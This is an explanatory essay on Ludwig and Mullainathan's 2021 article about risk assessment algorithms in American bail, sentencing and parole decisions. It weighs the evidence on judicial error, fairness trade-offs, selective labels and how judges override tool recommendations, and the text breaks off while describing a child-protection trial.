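# "Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers": Ludwig and Mullainathan on algorithms in criminal justice

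## What does the article claim, and what evidence does it start from?

*Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) is an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, two economists then at the University of Chicago. It examines the use of algorithms in American criminal justice, especially risk assessment tools, which are formulas or models that score how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, often with a recommendation attached. Statistical models for this purpose date back to the 1920s, and New York City adopted a pretrial tool in the 1960s. Machine learning raised hopes of better tools, but by 2021 those hopes had largely faded. Many critics blamed the technology itself, arguing that the training data reflect the bias of past policing, that no number captures everything a judge must weigh, and that nobody can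 see how the resulting model works. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept much of the critics' evidence but disagree that the technology is to blame.

Their argument has five premises:

1. Judges and parole boards predict badly, decide like cases differently and treat racial groups unequally.
2. A well-built algorithm could do better. Statistical prediction is on average more accurate than human prediction, the same inputs always produce the same score, and a formula has no built-in loyalty to any group, although it can pick up bias in training.
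3. The tools that courts have adopted have mostly disappointed, and some have done harm.
4. The fault lies with people: builders who overlooked basic problems in the data and in how judges would use the output, agencies that could not tell a good tool from a bad one, and regulators who required no test.
5. People can repair both the construction and the oversight, and an algorithm is easier to repair than a human mind.

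"Fragile" in the title refers to the fourth premise, since one poor design choice can ruin an otherwise sound tool. The case for repairing these tools rather than abandoning them depends on the first premise, and specifically on how bad the judges are. A tool with known faults may still be worth having if judges do worse without it. Ludwig and Mullainathan have a stake in this question, because their research centre helped to build the risk assessment tool that New York City introduced in 2019.

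### Three decisions and one technique

The article covers decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge weighs the risk that the defendant will flee or commit a new crime, and chooses among release on recognizance (a promise to return to court, without bail or supervision), release under conditions, bail, and jail. At sentencing, a judge sets the punishment for someone found guilty, considering the crime, the chance of another one, the offender's remorse and society's sense of what the offender deserves. A parole board decides when a prisoner with a sentence of, say, four to seven years may leave. Prediction plays the largest part in pretrial release, which is why most recent research concerns that decision. A forecast of new crime covers only a fraction of what matters at sentencing, a mismatch that Ludwig and Mullainathan call omitted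 payoff bias.

The technique is supervised learning, which uses facts about a case (*x*) to predict an outcome (*y*), called the label, such as a missed court date. The builder collects past cases in which both the facts and the outcome are known, and specifies how much each kind of wrong prediction should count. A training algorithm then uses those cases to find the rule that predicts the label with the least error. This rule is a second algorithm, the predictor, which turns the facts of a new case into a score. In ordinary linear regression, for example, the least-squares procedure does the training, and the fitted coefficients make up the predictor. Newer methods, such as random forests and neural networks, can find complicated relationships that nobody specified in advance, and can use text, audio or video. They can also fit patterns that are peculiar to one dataset, so builders train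 on one part of the data and test on another. Finally, somebody has to decide which scores lead to a recommendation of release, which is a policy choice that data can't settle.

Neither of the two best-known American tools uses modern machine learning. COMPAS, a commercial product that predicts reoffending, seems to be based largely on human judgment about which factors matter. The Public Safety Assessment, which the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed for pretrial decisions, takes its weights from logistic regression, a long-established statistical method. By 2021 courts were using it throughout Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah and in cities such as Chicago and Houston. These facts support the fourth premise, because machine learning can hardly have caused the failures of tools that don't use it. But the record of older tools is also a poor guide to what a modern one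 would do, so the second premise needs separate evidence.

### The case against the judges

As evidence that judges make errors, Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study from the 1970s in Essex County, New Jersey. Eighteen judges sentenced 962 felony offenders (the article says 960) and wrote down how likely each one was to commit new crimes. Researchers then followed the arrest records for 20 years. The article puts the correlation between forecast and outcome at about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the original report, *Effects of Judges' Sentencing Decisions on Criminal Careers* (Gottfredson 1999), the judges' predictions accounted for about 6 percent of the differences in new arrests, while a risk measure that combined age, drug use, type of crime and other facts accounted for 23 percent. Seven of the 18 judges had no ability to predict whether an offender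 would commit a new crime.

The formula had some advantages that it could not have in court. Gottfredson derived it from the whole sample, so the 23 percent probably overstates how well it would predict new cases, and its inputs included race and the judges' own ratings of each arrest record. Even so, it would have had to lose most of its predictive power to do as poorly as the judges. More recent evidence comes from New York City, where Ludwig and Mullainathan, with Jon Kleinberg and two other computer scientists, concluded in 2018 that judges were releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. They had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem.

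The main figure on inconsistency comes from the same New York research. Where cases are assigned to judges at random, each judge should see a similar mix of defendants over time. Yet the most lenient fifth of the city's judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth. Individual judges also appear to be inconsistent from one case to the next. Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win, and that the effect was larger among judges who had graduated from the university.

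Discrimination is harder to measure, because a gap in release rates between Black and white defendants could reflect differences in risk that the judge sees and the researcher does not. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) therefore tried to compare people with the same potential for misconduct before trial. Nobody can observe that potential in a person who stays in jail. But if a judge released everyone, the outcomes would show the average risk of each racial group, and some New York judges come fairly close. The economists extrapolated from those judges to estimate each group's average risk, then used the estimates to correct the release rates of all the others. The correction reduced the gap from 6.8 percentage points to 4.2, so 62 percent of it remained, which the article describes as "around two-thirds".

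Arnold and colleagues count any racial difference in the treatment of equally risky people as discrimination, whatever the judge's motive. Their figure therefore includes statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race, or something correlated with it, as a rough sign of risk. A judge without any hostility could add to the gap by relying heavily on criminal records, and so could a risk assessment tool. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that parole may be an exception to the general pattern, since studies of parole boards have not consistently found substantial racial bias.

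### Hot days and asylum cases

One piece of the evidence on inconsistency no longer holds up. The article includes a chart from *Temperature and Decisions* (2019), in which Heyes and Saberian matched some 207,000 immigration cases from 2000 to 2004 with the weather outside. They reported that a 10°F rise in temperature reduced decisions in the applicant's favour by 6.55 percent, or about 1.1 percentage points, even though the judges sat in climate-controlled buildings.

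The year after Ludwig and Mullainathan published, Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found several mistakes in the data. The data paired the immigration court in Arlington, Virginia, with the weather in Arlington, Texas, calculated daytime averages using Greenwich time instead of local time, and counted withdrawn or abandoned applications, more than a quarter of the total, as refusals by the judge. After Spamann corrected these errors, the estimated effect shrank by two-thirds, to 0.4 percentage points with an equally large standard error, which is no evidence of an effect. In a much longer run of cases, from 1990 to 2019, judges granted asylum slightly more often on hotter days. Spamann also found no effect in federal criminal sentencing.

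Heyes and Saberian (2022) replied in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, where they admitted errors but described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". They also acknowledged Spamann's findings about other periods. Their result now depended on a new step, removing Chinese applicants, who made up about a quarter of the cases. Many of these applicants had applied under special provisions for people fleeing coercive population control, and Heyes and Saberian argued that judges decided such claims on different criteria.

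David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, reviewed the dispute in the form of a judicial opinion, *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (Roodman 2025), and sided with Spamann. If the special provisions had left judges little discretion, their grant rates for Chinese applicants should have been similar, but they varied as much as the rates for everyone else. Roodman saw only one viable explanation for the full set of results, which was that researchers or journals had selected for a striking finding at some point between the first regression and publication. For courts elsewhere, he lists studies from Texas and India that found some effect of heat and one from Australia that found essentially none.

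The wider case on inconsistency does not depend on this study. Spamann himself notes that grant rates among the middle half of immigration judges span more than 20 percentage points, even after adjusting for recorded features of their cases. A more serious objection is that grant rates alone don't show how often judges would disagree on the same case. As Auerbach and Sobel (2026) point out in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, two judges who each grant half of all applications might agree on every case or on none. They compared immigration judges only with colleagues who were scheduled on the same day and could have received the same case, and found limited disparity and substantial potential agreement.

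That result is probably due in part to how Auerbach and Sobel coded outcomes. They treated every case that did not end in asylum as "not granted", and about 60 percent of their cases closed without a grant or a denial. Many of those would have closed the same way before any judge, and each one counts towards agreement. The objection is also weaker against the New York figure. If a lenient judge would release 75 percent of a group of defendants and a strict judge would release 50 percent of the same group, they must disagree about at least a quarter of the group. Two judges picked at random may well disagree less.

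### Similar cases before 21 magistrates

Direct comparison of similar cases is rarer. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted it with 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case, the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which allows release without upfront payment, and a bond secured by cash bail. The researchers repeatedly compared one case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. The decisions matched about 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate decided both cases, but only about 55 percent of the time when the magistrates were different.

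Manchanda and colleagues call the second figure close to random guessing, which would be right if the two outcomes were equally common. But 82.5 percent of the cases ended without a personal bond, and two magistrates who refused at that rate without looking at the file would agree about 71 percent of the time. Neither the first figure nor the second has an obvious benchmark, so the gap between them is better evidence than either one alone. That gap may itself be somewhat too large, because the researchers had first removed the decisions that did not fit a magistrate's usual pattern.

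For each magistrate, the researchers generated every small decision tree (a short sequence of yes-or-no questions) that predicted the rulings about as well as the best one. The removed decisions were the roughly 18 percent that none of these trees predicted correctly. The team then read the hearing records for 100 of them and found an explanation each time. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with boxes ticked for two incompatible kinds of bond. In others, the magistrate knew of charges or custody outside the county. In the rest, something that came up at the hearing decided the ruling. For instance, two men faced the same charge of family assault, and only the one whose attack was less severe received a personal bond.

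With such cases set aside, a decision tree at most five questions deep reproduced at least 85 percent of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. So each magistrate followed a distinct set of rules. All of them considered age, but the models of two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94 percent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. This strongly supports the claim that a defendant's fate depends on which magistrate hears the case. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a judge's departures from a pattern are mere noise, since the magistrates in the sample often knew something that the database lacked. The possibility of such knowledge gives rise to what Ludwig and Mullainathan call the override problem, the question of when a human should depart from an algorithm's recommendation.

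### The tools' own record

Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica made the best-known charge against the tools in 2016. They reported that COMPAS had a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, meaning that among people who did not reoffend, it had marked a larger share of Black defendants as likely to. Other researchers replied that this is only one way to measure fairness. Another is calibration by race, which means that people with the same score have the same actual outcome rate whatever their race. A third is statistical parity, which means equal rates of a recommendation or decision, such as release, across groups, even if the groups differ in risk.

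Calibration and equal false-positive rates conflict when groups have different base rates, or overall rates of reoffending. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, with 40 future reoffenders in the first and 20 in the second. In each group, a tool catches three-quarters of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of its warnings are correct. It then wrongly flags 20 of the 60 people who would not reoffend in the first group, but only 10 of the 80 in the second. To equalize those rates, the builder must either let the same warning mean a different chance of reoffending in each group or let the tool miss a larger share of reoffenders in one of them. Only perfect prediction removes this choice. Ludwig and Mullainathan state the conflict without mentioning missed reoffenders, but the two criteria are incompatible only if the tool must also miss the same share of reoffenders in both groups.

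COMPAS could therefore show the disparity that ProPublica found and still be calibrated by race. The Public Safety Assessment fails the calibration test, at least in Kentucky. At some scores there, white defendants had a higher rate of new arrests or missed court dates than Black defendants with the same score, so the tool favoured white defendants. At other scores it favoured Black defendants. The data cover only defendants whom judges released, so the pattern among all defendants could be different.

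Fairness aside, many tools achieved little. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 tools used in American prisons and other correctional settings and rated their predictive validity "moderate at best". Megan Stevenson found that judges could return to their previous decision patterns a few years after a tool was introduced. In other places, the tools did not produce the fall in pretrial detention that policymakers had wanted.

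The last complaint is about secrecy. When a vendor keeps its formula private, the defence cannot examine the evidence against the defendant, which Ludwig and Mullainathan see as straining both due process and the Sixth Amendment right to confront one's accusers. Manchanda and colleagues maintain that most risk assessment tools in criminal justice are open to inspection and that COMPAS was the damaging exception. They suggest that if its formula had been public, judges and lawyers would have known that the score depended largely on age and criminal history, and the argument about its fairness might never have started.

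## How can design choices make an algorithm fail?

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that people who build algorithms overlook two problems familiar to economists. The outcome an algorithm predicts may cover only part of what a judge has to decide, and past judges' decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. Either problem can make a bad algorithm look good, so both matter as much in testing an algorithm as in building it.

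### When the prediction is only part of the decision

Omitted payoff bias arises when an algorithm leaves out something the decision-maker values, which economists call a payoff. It threatens nearly all of these algorithms, because they predict a single outcome and judges often have to weigh several things.

The danger is smaller in pretrial release because the law gives judges a narrower aim. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe the rules in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there must release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, and may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. They may not, for instance, detain someone for refusing to admit guilt. At sentencing, remorse and blame also count. Crime is more common among the young, so a young offender tends to get a high risk score, but a judge may also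 think a young offender less to blame. A judge who simply followed the score would punish young offenders more heavily.

Ludwig and Mullainathan's remedy is to start from a model of what the judge is trying to achieve. This is easier for bail than for sentencing, where judges disagree about the purpose of punishment. But even bail involves several outcomes. A tool that predicts only missed court dates could recommend jail for a disorganised shoplifter and release for a violent man who always turns up, so it might reduce missed court dates while making the city less safe.

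Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the New York City study on which much of the 2021 article builds. They trained an algorithm on past bail cases to predict failure to appear in court, the risk that state law required judges to consider. Their method, gradient boosted trees, builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They then simulated using the algorithm's predictions to decide who went free. This could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates.

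The team then checked outcomes that the algorithm had not been trained to predict. The algorithm also did better than the judges on re-arrest, violence of any kind and serious violence, and it could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. The results held up when the researchers allowed for judges caring about a defendant's job or marriage. They could not rule out every aim a judge might have, but their check was much wider than Ludwig and Mullainathan found elsewhere in the field.

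Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges value. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, report that he estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic errors when predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions where those errors occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. When the algorithm made all the decisions, whether it improved on the judges depended on how a policymaker weighed jailing against misconduct. Rambachan's result therefore gives stronger support to the claim that judges make correctable mistakes than to replacing judges with an algorithm.

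Many of the judges' mistakes in New York involved the current charge. The judges tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than starting with the riskiest. Even a model that the researchers trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges did, presumably because it left out their day-to-day inconsistency.

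Much of the gain may therefore come from consistency rather than sophisticated modelling. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods is mixed, possibly because the usual inputs, such as age and criminal history, contain few complicated patterns. They also cite a 2025 study by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations produced more errors than judges deciding alone, particularly false alarms about reoffending.

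### The people whose outcomes nobody saw

The selective labels problem arose in the New York simulations only when the algorithm was more lenient than the judge. If the algorithm would detain someone whom the judge released, the researcher can assume that the person, once in jail, would have missed no court dates and committed no crimes outside it. But if the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, the researcher has no record of what that person would have done if released. Hiring data have the same gap, because a firm sees the job performance only of the people it hired.

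An algorithm can look safer than it is if we assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge jails 20 of them after hearing something worrying in court, and 8 of the 80 released defendants miss a court date. At that 10 percent rate, only 2 of the 20 jailed defendants would have missed court. But if the judge was right to worry, the true number might be 12, and an algorithm that recommended releasing everyone would look much safer than it was. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac made this kind of assumption when they simulated the effects of a Virginia sentencing tool, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat that simulation as tentative.

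The gap also affects training. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that an algorithm trained only on released defendants estimates the risk of people whom a judge already considered safe enough to release. This differs from the risk of everyone who comes before the court. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that this could make a tool less accurate, and see it as one more reason to test the finished tool properly.

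Missing outcomes can result from a defendant's lack of money as well as a judge's decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge may set bail that the defendant cannot pay. Two people with the same risk and the same bail can then have different outcomes recorded, because one can pay and is released while the other stays in jail. A builder who treats every detention as a judge's forecast of danger will misread some detentions caused by poverty.

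### Using lenient judges as a test

Kleinberg and colleagues found a way to compare the algorithm with judges without guessing at the missing outcomes. Their method uses the large differences in leniency among judges who see similar defendants. The researcher starts with the people whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all on record, and has the algorithm choose more of them to detain until the release rate matches that of stricter judges. Researchers call the method contraction because the algorithm only shrinks the released group. The numbers below are invented.

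| Who decides | Defendants | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 1,000 | 900 | 90 |
| Strict judges | 1,000 | 800 | 70 |
| Lenient judges, then the algorithm | 1,000 | 800 | 50 |

In the last row, the algorithm picks out the 100 riskiest of the lenient judges' 900 releases, 40 of whom had missed court. That leaves 50 failures among 800 people, compared with the strict judges' 70. The strict judges detained 100 more people than the lenient ones and prevented 20 missed court dates. The algorithm prevented 40 with the same number of extra detentions. Choosing 100 of the 900 at random would have prevented about 10, so in this example the strict judges did better than chance, and the algorithm did better than the strict judges.

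The comparison depends on courts assigning cases to judges effectively at random. If the strict judges had harder caseloads, their 70 failures would be weak evidence of their skill. The algorithm must also have been trained on cases outside the comparison.

Even under those conditions, the test is limited. The 100 people whom the lenient judges jailed stay in jail, so nobody learns how they would have behaved if released. The last row also partly reflects the lenient judges' decisions, because they had already removed those 100 using whatever they saw in court. Strictly, the test shows only that an algorithm can choose the next people to detain better than strict judges do, though Ludwig and Mullainathan say it confirms that algorithms predict risk "much more accurately" than judges. The estimate of 41.9 percent fewer people in jail goes further, because it involves releasing people whom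 judges had jailed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try several assumptions about their behaviour.

### Newer methods and their assumptions

Angelova and colleagues use the same kind of extrapolation for risk groups that Arnold and colleagues used for racial groups. They take everyone whose score falls below a cut-off and compare judges who released different shares of that group, looking at the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released. Suppose the rate is 10 percent for judges who release 80 percent of the group and 11 percent for those who release 90 percent. Extending the line suggests a rate of about 12 percent if everyone were released. Repeating this for many cut-offs lets the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The method does not require all judges to be equally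 good at predicting misconduct.

Extending the line is risky if the last people to be released would be much more dangerous than the trend implies. Angelova and colleagues therefore also tried stopping at the most lenient judge and calculating only upper and lower limits for the remaining defendants, and the results were similar. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses differences among judges, but treats assignment to a judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes a defendant's chance of release without otherwise affecting the defendant's behaviour. Unlike contraction, which is only a rule of thumb, this approach formally describes what can be learned about the missing outcomes.

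When cases are not assigned at random, researchers can instead test how wrong their estimates might be. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) adds a hypothetical unrecorded factor that affects both the judge's decision and the chance that the defendant misses court. Researchers can then vary the factor's strength to see how strong it must be to overturn a result. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses assumed limits on hidden information to calculate a range for an algorithm's performance. A wide range is less useful to a court than a single figure, but it better reflects the uncertainty if the judges knew a great deal that the data omit.

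None of these methods can produce an outcome for someone who had no chance of release. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling such gaps by using agreement among decision-makers. If judges consistently detain a certain kind of defendant, the builder treats that kind as high-risk. This makes sense if the agreement reflects good judgment, but the algorithm will learn a statute or a shared prejudice if that is why the judges agree.

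### False arrests in the inputs and in the label

Ludwig and Mullainathan regard racial bias in algorithms as largely another case of omitted payoff bias. Society wants decisions to be fair as well as accurate, but the builder aims only for accuracy. The builder may then train the tool on arrests for minor offences, where police have the most discretion and bias can therefore influence arrests most. An agency may also judge the tool by its accuracy alone. This account fits a builder who never compares results across racial groups. It explains bad data less convincingly, since even a builder who cared only about predicting crime accurately would want to exclude false arrests.

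In their main example, Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false but none of the arrests of white residents are. A model that cannot use race has to treat every arrest as equally informative. If a white defendant and a minority defendant each have four prior arrests, two of the minority defendant's arrests are false on average, but the model counts all four for both defendants.

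Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone with no record has a 10 percent chance of missing court, and that each genuine arrest adds 5 percentage points. White defendants with four arrests then have a 30 percent risk, while minority defendants with four arrests have an average risk of 20 percent. If the two groups are equally common among people with four arrests, the race-blind model gives everyone 25 percent, and so fails the test of calibration by race. A race-aware model can learn that four arrests of a minority defendant carry about as much information as two arrests of a white one. This corrects the group average, but it still understates the risk for a minority defendant whose four arrests were all genuine and overstates it for one who did nothing. Using a different release threshold for each group could have a similar effect. Current discrimination law may prohibit either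 approach.

The correction works here because police do not decide who misses court. Ludwig and Mullainathan also apply their example to the risk of re-arrest, where the correction is less reliable because false arrests distort the label too. Suppose that 20 of every 100 released defendants in each group commit a new crime and are arrested for it. If half of minority arrests are false, police also arrest 20 minority defendants who committed no new crime. The re-arrest rate is then 40 percent for the minority group and 20 percent for the white group, even though both groups committed the same amount of crime.

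With no other information about defendants, a race-blind model would predict a 30 percent chance of re-arrest for everyone, while a race-aware model would predict 40 percent for minority defendants and 20 percent for white defendants. Using race makes the predictions less fair and, as forecasts of crime, no more accurate on average. A calibration check would not reveal the error, because 40 percent of the minority defendants were re-arrested. Race-aware prediction can therefore correct bias in the inputs only if the builder has a trustworthy label.

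Ludwig and Mullainathan's partial answer is to use serious offences, where police may have less discretion, or to use convictions instead of arrests. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses convictions, on the grounds that they require much stronger evidence than arrests, so people recorded as reoffenders almost certainly did reoffend. However, the data omit crimes that go undetected or never lead to a conviction.

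Police also influence convictions, because someone has to be arrested before a court can convict them. Heavier policing of one neighbourhood can therefore still produce more convictions there for the same behaviour. By Ludwig and Mullainathan's figures, 90 to 95 percent of American convictions come from plea bargains, so a trial rarely tests the evidence. Restricting the label to serious offences brings back omitted payoff bias if the judge is also responsible for preventing lesser crimes, because the tool then leaves out part of the decision.

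Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failure to appear. This supports New York's choice of label, but it does not help judges in states that also require them to assess danger to the public.

### Fairness among equally accurate models

Builders can sometimes make a tool fairer without making it less accurate. Models with similar overall accuracy often disagree about particular people, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Suppose two models each make 30 mistakes in a sample of 100 Black and 100 white defendants. One makes 20 about Black defendants and 10 about white defendants, while the other makes 15 about each. A builder who looks only at total accuracy has no reason to prefer either model, but one who also values equal error rates can choose the second without accepting more mistakes overall.

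Where fairness does require giving up something else, Ludwig and Mullainathan want local policymakers to decide how much to give up. They say algorithms have "equity knobs" that a builder can adjust to suit a particular government's aims, as their team tried to do in New York City. The most widely used tools, however, were built for many places at once and do not reflect the preferences of any one of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how a builder can remove correlations with race from the data, add a fairness constraint during training, or correct the scores afterwards. A county could use any of these methods to reduce the racial gap in detention, for instance, while accepting a few more missed court dates.

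To make that choice, the county needs to know how much accuracy it would lose for a given gain in fairness, and the selective labels problem again makes this hard to measure. When judges acted on information missing from the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of measuring error. A precise answer requires assuming that release was unrelated to risk among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that every kind of defendant had a real chance of release. The first assumption fails if judges learn something useful at the hearing, and the second fails wherever the law rules out release.

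## What happens when judges can overrule the algorithm?

Risk assessment tools are only advisory in American courts, so even an accurate one achieves little unless judges use it well. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that the people who build these tools have given this too little thought. But they don't conclude that judges should always follow the tool, because a judge may have information that it lacks.

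### When the judge knows more

An algorithm can learn from far more past cases than any judge can remember, but a judge often knows more about the current case, as the magistrates in Harris County did. The override problem arises because judges don't always use that knowledge well.

Ludwig and Mullainathan contrast a judge who makes good use of information the algorithm lacks with one who draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a tool recommends releasing a man with no criminal record, but the judge learns at the hearing that he has just bought a one-way ticket abroad. An algorithm that had this fact would also predict a missed court date, so the judge is right to overrule the tool. Suppose instead that the judge finds the man sullen and takes this as a sign that he will flee. If an algorithm with information about his manner would still predict that he will return to court, the judge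 should have followed the recommendation.

Both examples assume that the judge cares only about the outcome the tool predicts. A judge may also accept the forecast but depart from the recommendation for another legitimate reason. The override is then due to omitted payoff bias, not a bad prediction. A count of overrides doesn't show which explanation applies.

Much research treats overrides as a problem to eliminate. Psychologists call people's reluctance to follow a prediction tool "algorithm aversion", a term that suggests the tool is nearly always right. Ludwig and Mullainathan object that few people would like being effectively replaced, and that a judge who complies blindly ignores whatever they know themselves. Judges and algorithms might do better together than either would alone, but judges would first have to learn when their own judgment is better than the algorithm's and when it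 is worse. That requires some understanding of the tool. For instance, a judge who doesn't realise that a score already includes old warrants may count them twice.

Explaining a tool well is difficult because people often accept empty explanations. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people queuing for a photocopier were as willing to let someone go ahead who said "because I need to make copies" as someone who gave a real reason. Ludwig and Mullainathan think courts also owe defendants an explanation, since "it's a complicated black box" is no reason to jail anyone. They cite a medical study as evidence that better design can help. Philipp Tschandl and colleagues tried several ways of showing doctors an algorithm's output, and one led to better diagnosis of skin cancer than either the doctors or the algorithm achieved alone.

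### Which judges beat the algorithm?

Angelova and colleagues tested whether overrides improve bail decisions, using cases from a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a risk score, a recommendation and the information behind it. They also saw facts the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, the judges overruled 12 percent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

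A strict judge can achieve a low misconduct rate by jailing more people, so the researchers compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 miss court or commit a new crime. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 14 such failures, the judge chose worse than the algorithm. The difference in this invented case is 2.5 percentage points, close to the real average of 2.4.

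About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of them chose no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The two groups were similar in demographics, politics and experience, but the weaker judges were more likely to have a background in law enforcement. The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case. After they heard about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate fell in later work periods, by up to about 12 percentage points. The stronger judges showed no such pattern.

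In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race. The stronger judges put more weight on substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, neither of which the algorithm considered. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They also note that the study covered only 62 judges, so the description of the stronger group is based on about six people.

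These results show that both kinds of judge Ludwig and Mullainathan describe exist, but that those who misuse extra knowledge are much more common. The results are also a problem for the argument against full compliance. On these figures, a court that couldn't identify its few skilled judges would have had less misconduct at the same release rate if every judge had followed the algorithm. Discretion is worth keeping there only if the court can find a way to identify those judges, teach the others to decide as they do, or point to a legitimate aim that the misconduct rate doesn't measure. The study did not compare judges who had the tool with judges who didn't, so we can't tell from it whether the tool improved decisions.

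### What a recommendation adds to a prediction

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a change in Kentucky that came close to separating the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Judges there already had access to a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not set money bail for anyone with a low or moderate predicted risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so the recommendation should not have changed bail decisions if judges cared only about the prediction.

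Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50 percent in low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to high-risk cases. Albright treats this as an upper limit, because the policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some may have ignored before the policy. To estimate how often judges had already used them, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changed but the recommendation did not. Albright compared the jump in judges' decisions at that boundary before and after the policy, and the results suggested that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

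Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. If it is right, a recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's predictions, which gives considerable power to the people who choose the threshold. The effect may not last, however. The return to old habits that Megan Stevenson found happened under this same Kentucky policy, as official support for the tool weakened.

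Judges can use the same protection to justify harsher decisions. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and found that they cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive conditions. They were trying to reconcile heavy caseloads, the legal requirement to impose the least restrictive conditions, and public scrutiny. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a judge can agree with a tool without having been persuaded by it.

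### Effects in courts and in child protection

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One of their sources, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues' review of 22 observational studies, found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see little sign that judges rely on the tools too much. Judges often override them, and in Virginia a sentencing tool's influence declined over time.

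They give particular weight to the first randomised trial in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases. Decisions made with the Public Safety Assessment agreed with its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of decisions made without it. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together* that the trial involved only one judge, which makes this evidence weaker than it appears. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues' finding about the tool's extra errors comes from the same trial and supports Ludwig and Mullainathan's caution about compliance.

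Grimon and Mills ran a trial in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For 4,681 children, they randomized whether the team discussing the case could see an algorithm's score. The score, from 1 to 20, reflected the chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

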